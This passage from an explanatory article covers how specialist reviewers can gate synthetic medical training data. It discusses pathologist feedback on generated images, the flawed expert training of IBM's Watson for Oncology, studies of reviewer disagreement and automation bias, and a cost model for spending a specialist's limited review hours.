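In the more convincing test, the researchers trained classifiers on each set of synthetic images and had them identify cells in held-out real images. The F1 score was 60.3 without feedback, 63.5 with automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier, and 75.8 with the pathologist's feedback. Training on real images gave 79.0. Even a tenth of the pathologist's verdicts, about 400, brought a significant improvement.

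A quarter of the new images still failed, including 60% of the monocyte images. The original generator's images passed 38% of the time in the first round and 21% in the later one, a difference too large to be chance in samples of this size. Either a second pathologist was stricter or the same one had become stricter, and the model trained to predict the verdicts would have learned whichever standard it was given.

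MINIM, a generator for eye scans, chest X-rays and other medical images, uses ratings in much the same way. *Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications* explains that clinicians score each image from 1 to 3 for quality and for how well it matches the written description, and these scores guide further training. Chen and Ng (2025) report in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Image Generation* that 91% of one type of eye scan then received the top score.

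Chen and Ng also report that adding synthetic images raised diagnostic accuracy on chest CT scans from 58% to 79%. Accuracy in identifying a lung cancer mutation rose from 81.5% with real scans alone to 95.4% with five synthetic scans for every real one. These comparisons show the value of the images but can't separate the clinicians' contribution from the generator's. Clinicians came closest to acting as a separate output gate for retinal vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels in the eye, where they selected the synthetic scans and diagnosis improved. MINIM still needs testing on new patients in a range of clinics.

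### When the panel is the source of the error

Experts can also introduce the errors that a gate is supposed to stop. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, a program IBM sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. The medical news site STAT saw parts of two internal IBM presentations from mid-2017. Its article *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that IBM's specialists and customers had found multiple examples of unsafe advice, and that the presentations largely blamed the training.

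One or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about these numbers. In one example, the program recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a prominent warning against use in such patients because it can cause fatal bleeding. STAT doesn't trace this advice to a particular training case, so its cause is uncertain. The presentations contained no mention of harm to patients.

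IBM replied that it had improved the program through continuous feedback and 11 software releases in a year, which had added national guidelines. In a statement quoted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018), the company disputed the accuracy and timeliness of STAT's account and said the products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

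Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was part of a system test, not a real person, and that the program was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. It also defended the hypothetical cases, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). The developers had started with real patients' records, but IBM found hypothetical cases more suitable because old records reflect old standards of care and cover only treatments the hospital's own patients had received.

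This argument is reasonable, and developers make a similar one for generating rare-disease cases. But an invented case also contains its writer's preferences. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation that appeared in Scientific American, describes a training session that STAT watched. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers were deciding what the program should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The evidence was thin, but the doctors had to mark each treatment green, orange or red, with no way to record in the colour how unsure they were.

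One of the lead trainers called the result "a very unapologetic bias", grounded in the hospital's vast experience, and wanted to share that experience with doctors who seldom see the rarer cancers. The head of IBM's health division denied that relying on one hospital caused bias, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Hospitals with fewer specialists relied on the program more, and they were probably the least able to notice bad advice.

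The panel's preferences did not match practice everywhere. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the program, which agreed with doctors' decisions in 23.2% to 95.83% of cases. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and where the recommended treatments were hard to get. The rate of agreement doesn't prove whether the program was right or wrong.

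The doctors who wrote the cases would have approved them if they had also been the reviewers. It would have been better to start from published guidelines and mark the hospital's own approaches separately, as one of the presentations suggested, so that a reader from another hospital could see which advice came from the panel. For a rare disease, the seed reviewer should also be someone who didn't make the original diagnoses.

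### How far to trust the reviewer

Independent reviewers disagree more often than one reviewer's approval would suggest. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers put errors into answers to medical questions and asked 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, whether each error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of answers. They agreed on 69.2%, close to the roughly 68% expected by chance when both reviewers answer "yes" about 80% of the time, as these reviewers did.

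Excluding four of the 13 error types, among them invented evidence and overconfidence, raised reviewer agreement to 84%. Reviewers mostly agreed about wrong doses and thresholds. They had to judge whether an error mattered, which is harder than judging whether it exists, so a gate will probably work better if reviewers answer narrow questions, such as whether the age of onset is right.

Reviewers also tend to accept what a machine suggests, even against contrary evidence, which researchers call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but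 only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI system was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real clinics, but a specialist who reads a synthetic case with the diagnosis printed at the top is in a similar position.

The effect varies between groups. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, despite trusting them less than the correct ones. Its discussion section cites a contrasting study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

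Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer may not be enough to reveal a failing generator. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested 48 physicians with an AI system that became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards, six reported noticing the decline without being asked about it directly, and 18 said they had noticed when asked. Half of the physicians had assessed each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they were no better at noticing, with 8 of 24 compared with 10 of 24 among the rest. Their trust in the AI did fall, so they may have sensed a problem without identifying it. A hospital should therefore track how often reviewers reject cases from each version of the generator, and slip in some cases with known mistakes to measure what reviewers miss.

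Planted mistakes would also show whether specialists miss more as they tire. Useful numbers on this are lacking. Wu and colleagues name heavy caseloads, lack of time and decision fatigue as threats to the quality of cancer teams' decisions, but a hospital can't work out from this how many synthetic cases a specialist can read before missing more mistakes. If specialists caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes in the first hour and 12 of 20 in the fourth, shorter sessions would be worth trying. Shuffling the cases would keep a specialist from reading all of one patient's variants while tired.

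Hiring more reviewers is often impossible in a rare field. Alshreef lists limited specialist exposure among the basic problems of rare breast cancers. General physicians seem to be a poor substitute, since their unaided scores were low in Chen and colleagues' trial. Repairing bad cases probably takes experts more time than rejecting them, since the physicians in He and colleagues' study had to rewrite so much.

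### Twenty hours of a specialist's time

Suppose a specialist needs 30 minutes to check a seed record properly and five minutes to read a variant. The 30 seeds would take 15 hours, and all 3,000 variants would take 250. The number of wrong training examples that an hour of checking removes is roughly

$$\frac{p\,s\,k}{t},$$

where $p$ is the chance that an item is wrong, $s$ the chance that the specialist notices, $k$ the number of training examples that the correction fixes, and $t$ the hours per item. The table assumes that the specialist notices half of all mistakes, and its error rates are invented for illustration.

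| What the specialist reads | Hours | Mistakes among the items | Training examples fixed, on average | Fixed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 seeds | 15 | 1 wrong diagnosis | 50 | 3.3 |
| 300 variants on which two models disagree | 25 | 60 separate mistakes | 30 | 1.2 |
| 60 random variants | 5 | 3 separate mistakes | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 60 random variants | 5 | 12 mistakes from one faulty prompt | About 600 | 120 |

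Reading random variants is an excellent way to discover a fault that many of them share, though it is a poor way to clean them one at a time. In the last row, the faulty prompt has spoiled a fifth of the variants. The specialist is almost certain to notice at least one of the 12 spoiled variants in the sample, and the developers can then correct the prompt and replace all 600.

Variants on which models disagree contain more mistakes than random ones, and reading them also lets the specialist keep correct but unusual cases that would otherwise be discarded. But models often make the same mistakes, so they could agree on all 100 variants of the misdiagnosed patient.

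Checking the most amplified items first matters a great deal with a method like ADASYN, which multiplies some patients far more than others, but makes no difference when every seed has 100 variants. Rules and prompts count as items too. A binding rule of the kind TIMA uses can affect all 3,000 variants, so an hour spent reading the rules and prompts may be more useful than any hour spent on cases.

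With 20 hours for review, the hospital would do best to spend 15 on the seeds and five on 60 variants, two from each patient. A developer with thousands of seeds can't read them all and should start with the doubtful ones that have produced many variants.

The specialist should read the seeds with the diagnoses hidden, mixed with records of patients who have the common disorder. A specialist who is right 80% of the time will dispute about six of the 29 correct diagnoses and has an 80% chance of disputing the wrong one. The hospital could then order genetic tests for about seven patients instead of 30. The 80% may be too high for the misdiagnosed patient, whose blood results have already misled one doctor. If the hospital can afford a reliable test for all 30, it should test them all and have the specialist check the variants instead.
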